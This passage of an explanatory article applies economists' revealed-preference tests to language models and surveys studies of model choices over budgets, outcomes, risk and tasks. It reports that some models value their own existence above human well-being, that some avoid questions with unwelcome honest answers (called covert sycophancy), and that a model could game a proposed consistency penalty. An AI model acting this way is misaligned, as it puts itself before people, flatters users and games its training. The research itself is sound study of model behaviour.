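| Dependency graph (GEAR) | no | no | freely between unrelated criteria, less when a prerequisite fails |

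## What the choices of language models reveal about their utility

A language model trained on any of these rules may still trade goods off at rates different from those in its reward, so researchers have to infer its rates from its choices. Economists have long had the same problem with shoppers, and their standard test is whether any utility function could have produced a given set of choices.

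### A test based on budgets

Suppose an agent twice has 12 hours to divide between tasks A and B, and the time per unit changes between rounds.

| Round | Hours per unit of A and B | Units of A and B chosen | Hours the other round's bundle would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 9 |

In round 1, the agent could have completed 5 units of A and 2 of B in 9 hours and used the other 3 hours to complete more. It chose 2 of A and 5 of B instead, so it must prefer that bundle. In round 2 it chose 5 of A and 2 of B, although the other bundle would have taken only 9 hours, so that choice implies the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both goods fits both choices. Choosing 6 of A and 3 of B in round 1 and 3 of A and 6 of B in round 2 would have been consistent, because each bundle would have taken 15 hours in the other round,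 more than the 12 available.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to any number of choices. One chosen bundle is revealed preferred to a second if the agent could have afforded the second when it chose the first, or if a chain of such choices leads from the first to the second. An agent violates GARP if it chooses the second bundle when the first would have cost strictly less.

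Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds on a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It holds that choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, concave utility function that rises with the goods fits all of them. A computer can check this by looking for a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each round $t$ such that

$$u_s - u_t \le \lambda_t\, p_t\cdot(x_s - x_t) \quad\text{for all } s \text{ and } t,$$

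where $x_t$ is the chosen bundle and $p_t$ lists the costs. We can think of $u_t$ as the utility of the choice and $\lambda_t$ as the marginal utility of an hour. For the consistent pair of choices, $u_t = 0$ and $\lambda_t = 1$ work in both rounds, and the smaller of $a + 2b - 12$ and $2a + b - 12$ is a utility function that fits. The product $ab$ fits too.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly choices violate the axiom, the critical cost efficiency index. A bundle counts as available only if it requires at most a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which the choices satisfy the axiom, so consistent choices score 1. The contradiction in the table remains until the 12-hour budgets shrink to 9 hours, so the index there is 9/12 = 0.75.

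A score of 1 shows that some well-behaved utility function fits the agent's choices, but not whether that function is separable or homothetic. The Cobb–Douglas agent would score 1, and so would the Stone–Geary agent, whose preferences aren't homothetic, and the coding agent, whose preferences over tests and pages aren't separable.

The test is also easy to pass when there are many goods. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, calculate what share of all possible choices would satisfy GARP. In one example with two budgets, the share is 82% with two goods and 95% with three. In simulations with ten budgets and price differences taken from grocery data, the share exceeds 90% by nine goods. Choices violate GARP only when spending is concentrated on particular goods, which rarely happens when spending is random across many goods. More budgets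 make the test harder to pass, but even with 50 budgets, 95% of possible choices pass by the time there are 20 goods. Richer settings than the two-good experiments so far will therefore not necessarily make the test more demanding, although Andrews expects them to.

### Budget experiments with language models

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 budgets of 100 points to divide between two goods. The goods were two risky assets, money now or in a month, money for itself or for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each set 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 people. In one variation they stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and in another they offered 11 fixed bundles instead of a free division of the points. The table shows average efficiency indices.

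| Goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Random choice was unlikely to produce the high scores in the original version, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated the axiom. But rewording the prices leaves every budget unchanged, so an agent with a stable utility function should have scored just as high in the new versions. People's scores also fell in some of the new versions, though by less.

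Chen and colleagues fitted power curves or CES utility to the original choices. All four estimates of $\rho$ lay between 0.47 and 0.52, and all four weights were within about 0.01 of ½. An agent that simply divided its points in proportion to the units each point buys would give almost the same estimates. For example, if a point buys 2 units of meat or 1 of tomatoes, the agent would spend twice as many points on meat and get four times as much meat as tomatoes. At any prices, this split maximizes CES utility with $\rho = \tfrac12$ and equal weights. GPT-3.5 might therefore have scored well by dividing points in proportion to the numbers in the question, whatever the goods were. The CES form is also an assumption, and because it is homothetic, the estimates can't be used to test whether the model's preferences were.

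Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, adapted the budget test to moral questions, such as whether one may withhold the truth to spare someone pain. In each of 161 rounds, each of 39 models answered five questions at once by picking one of 100 combinations of answers that met a linear constraint, which served as the budget. Since the best answer to a moral question need not be the highest number on the scale, some "prices" were negative, and the fitted utility functions had a set point for each question. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of simulated random choosers. About two would be expected to do so by chance if all 39 had chosen at random, so some models' choices do follow a pattern, but most models failed this fairly lenient test.

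### Comparing descriptions of the world

Many things a model might value don't come in budgets. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of them, showing each pair in both orders. They then fitted a relative of the Bradley–Terry model in which the utility of each outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$:

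$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

Mazeika and colleagues also derive exchange rates between outcomes, and report that some models value their own existence above human well-being. Such rates depend on how utility is assumed to grow with quantity, as well as on the model's choices. Suppose the fitted utility is 0 for saving one hectare of forest, 1 for saving ten, and 3 for building a library. The library is worth 1,000 hectares if utility grows with the logarithm of the area, but only 28 if it grows linearly.

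Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a good fit to a fixed set of choices is weak evidence of coherent values. They took 100 of the outcomes and made three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Another language model checked that every step up was an improvement. They then had each model compare all seven versions with the same 30 statements. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. The table shows how often this held for three sizes of GPT-5.4.

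| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model was less consistent than the mid-sized one. The measure is strict, because even a drop from 50% to 48% at any of the six steps counts as a failure. If failures at different steps were independent, a score of 74% would mean a drop at about 5% of steps, and a score of 25% would mean one at about 20%.

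The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three outcomes picked at random usually differ a lot in value, so even a model that chooses inconsistently will rarely produce a cycle. Neighbouring versions of one outcome differ little in value, so small inconsistencies show up when a model compares them. A fitted utility function may therefore rank a parrot and a fall in poverty correctly and still be unreliable about the small changes that determine a marginal rate of substitution. Ajayi and colleagues also left out outcomes that could vary only in quantity, so their results don't directly test exchange rates between amounts.

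### Attitudes to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, varied amounts directly. They offered twelve models pairs of investment portfolios, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ in percent, and required a one-letter answer. For models with public weights, they read the scores that the network assigned to the letters A and B. The gap between these scores determines the odds of each answer, just as a gap in reward does in the Bradley–Terry formula, so they could measure the strength of a preference from a single question. For the other models they estimated it from repeated answers. They fitted the utility function

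$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

in which a positive $\beta$ means aversion to risk.

Every model had a positive $\beta$, from about 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 12% on average with a standard deviation of 35%, and another returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%. The riskier portfolio has the higher fitted utility for the Qwen model, and the safer one has the higher fitted utility for the Ministral model. If an investor delegates the choice without stating her attitude to risk, how much risk she takes depends on which model she uses.

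The quadratic form fitted the scores of the public models well, but only for average returns between 2% and 18%. Above that range it soon stops making sense, because with $\beta = 0.0114$, the Ministral estimate, it ranks a certain return of 50% below one of 44%. It also implies that aversion to proportional risks rises with the amount at stake, whereas the power curve has constant relative risk aversion. The experiment doesn't compare the two forms.

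The models always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their preferences rarely formed cycles. Their choices were much less consistent when something irrelevant changed. Given two identical portfolios, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals also changed the odds between those two. On Buchanan and Foster's index of this change, where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 and 0.92. A score of 0.12 means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15, and 0.92 means a factor of 1.2. Such shifts seldom reverse a strong preference, but they can decide a close choice. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders before estimating $\beta$, which removes the effect of position from the estimate but not from the model's behaviour.

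They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen $\beta$. For each training menu, they calculated the gap between the two letters' scores implied by the target utility, and adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between that gap and the model's actual gap. On new menus, a target of 0.0001 produced an estimate of 0.000087, and a target of 0.0045 produced 0.00456. Training also nearly eliminated the preference for one position. But with the higher target, adding an inferior portfolio changed the odds more than it had before training. They tested the trained models only on portfolios, with no reasoning before the answer, so it is unknown whether the new $\beta$ would carry over to an agent that plans a project.

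The prompt states the risks in these menus, but in most real decisions a model must estimate them, so a strange choice may come from a false belief instead of an unusual utility function. To separate the two, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) pairs a model's stated beliefs with a utility function estimated from its choices, and divides the resulting losses between mistaken beliefs and misaligned preferences. The models in that study fell observably short of maximising expected utility.

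### Choosing tasks and then doing them

The choices described above were all hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. In one experiment, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. At equal output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, and this difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

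In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They strongly favoured questions designed to elicit the kind of reflective essay they write when free to write anything. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user might not want to hear. This feature was estimated to reduce a question's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 14%. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy, but caution that their labels for the questions may stand in for other features.

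More capable models also had fewer cycles among questions, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues. The evidence was weaker for 180 professional tasks. After the researchers excluded models with a strong preference for one position, the correlation between capability and cycles was only −0.25 and could easily have been due to chance.

The model has to do the task, so its choice is more than a stated preference, but it isn't clear that a tedious task is a burden to a model. The experiments also reveal little about rates of exchange. If a model prefers 20 metaphors to 40, we still don't know how many sorted words would make up for one metaphor. The analysis of question features adds up one number per feature, so it assumes that an unwelcome truth counts the same whether the answer would help the user a little or a lot. This separability assumption has not been tested here.

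### Using the axiom in training

If inconsistent choices are a fault, developers could train against them. Andrews proposes generating budgets automatically, asking a model to divide them while it plays a fixed role, and adding a penalty of 1 minus the efficiency index to the training objective. The agent in the first table would get a penalty of 0.25. This method needs no human labels, and the penalty changes smoothly with the model's choices. The index can equal 1 despite a violation when one bundle costs exactly as much as another, but such ties are extremely unlikely if prices are drawn at random.

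Andrews describes similar penalties for probabilities and for choices under uncertainty. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to no rain. Someone who bets half a dollar against each gains 10 cents whether or not it rains, so the penalty is 0.1.

The proposal includes no experiment, and Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't make an objective good. A model could also avoid the budget penalty by ignoring what the goods are and spending half of every budget on each, because a Cobb–Douglas agent with equal weights would choose the same way. The penalty would therefore need to be paired with a reward that depends on what the model buys.

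Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, raise other objections to an earlier version of the proposal. A penalty might disturb training in unexpected ways, someone has to choose its weight, and the efficiency index is sensitive to how researchers design the budgets. They put the axiom into the training data instead. They generated 50,000 artificial consumers by drawing random bundles and keeping each one only if it didn't violate GARP. They used this data to fine-tune Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, and then had it predict the choices of 154 people in an investment experiment with three goods.

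Fine-tuning reduced the original model's error by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over longer horizons. It improved predictions for 121 of the 154 people, although only 20 of them satisfied the axiom themselves. The gain may come from something other than the axiom. The artificial consumers also spent exactly their budget every time, and a model can learn from that alone that higher prices mean smaller amounts. Fine-tuning on random bundles that exhaust the budget but violate GARP would separate the two explanations, and Aguiar and Kashaev report no such comparison. Their model predicts other people's choices, so the result doesn't show that such training would make an agent's own choices more consistent.

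### Testing for homothetic and separable choice

Economists can use the same data to test for a particular kind of utility function, such as a homothetic one. Consider the Stone–Geary agent, which needs at least 2 units of B. When it has 12 hours, and a unit of A takes 1 hour and a unit of B takes 2, it chooses 4 units of each. When it has 123 hours and a unit of B takes 1.5 hours, it chooses 60 units of A and 42 of B. These choices satisfy GARP. Now suppose the agent's preferences were homothetic, so that they could be represented by a utility $\varphi$ that doubles when the bundle doubles.

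- At the first costs, one twelfth of the large bundle, 5 and 3.5, would have taken exactly 12 hours. The agent chose 4 and 4, so the large bundle is worth at most 12 times as much as 4 and 4.
- At the second costs, 12.3 times the small bundle would have taken exactly 123 hours. The agent chose 60 and 42, so the large bundle is worth at least 12.3 times as much as 4 and 4.

Both can't be true, so the preferences aren't homothetic. In general, homothetic choices require that around every cycle of observations

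$$\frac{p_1\cdot x_2}{p_1\cdot x_1}\times\frac{p_2\cdot x_3}{p_2\cdot x_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_n\cdot x_1}{p_n\cdot x_n} \ge 1.$$

For the two choices above, the product is $12 \times 10/123 = 0.98$. If the costs had stayed the same, the product would have been exactly 1 whatever the agent chose, because an agent with linear utility might be indifferent among all these mixes.

The economist Hal Varian published tests for separability in 1983. If tests and pages form a separable group, the agent's choices between them must satisfy GARP on their own, whatever else it has. Suppose the coding agent with utility $10r + 3rt + p$ has 12 hours for tests and pages. When its whole program runs, a test takes 2 hours and a page 1 hour, and the agent writes 6 tests. When a tenth of the program runs, a test takes 1 hour and a page 2 hours, and the agent writes 6 pages. Each time, the other bundle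 would have taken only 6 hours. These choices violate GARP within the group, with an index of 0.5, even though the agent is maximising a utility function over all three goods.

Crawford and Tian explain that satisfying GARP overall and within each group is necessary but not sufficient for weak separability, and that no fast exact test is known. Testing whether utility is a sum across groups is easier because the conditions are linear. Both structures are far more restrictive than GARP alone. With 24 goods and ten budgets, 99.96% of possible choices satisfy GARP. If the goods form six groups of four, at most 7% pass the test for weak separability, and 0.5% pass the test for a sum.

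None of the experiments on language models described here tests for homotheticity or separability. An experiment that did could use a few goods and many budgets. To test homotheticity, it would give an agent 10, 100 and 1,000 hours for the same two tasks, and repeat this for several ratios of the time that a unit of each task takes. To test separability, it would fix the hours available for tests and pages and the time each takes, and vary a third good, such as the share of the program that runs. Because rewording alone lowered GPT-3.5's scores so much, each problem should appear in several wordings and orders, and a shift in the model's choices should count only if it exceeds the variation between wordings. The experiment should also sometimes replace a useful good with a worthless one that takes the same time. A model that still splits its hours evenly would pass both tests, but only because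 its choices don't depend on what the goods are.
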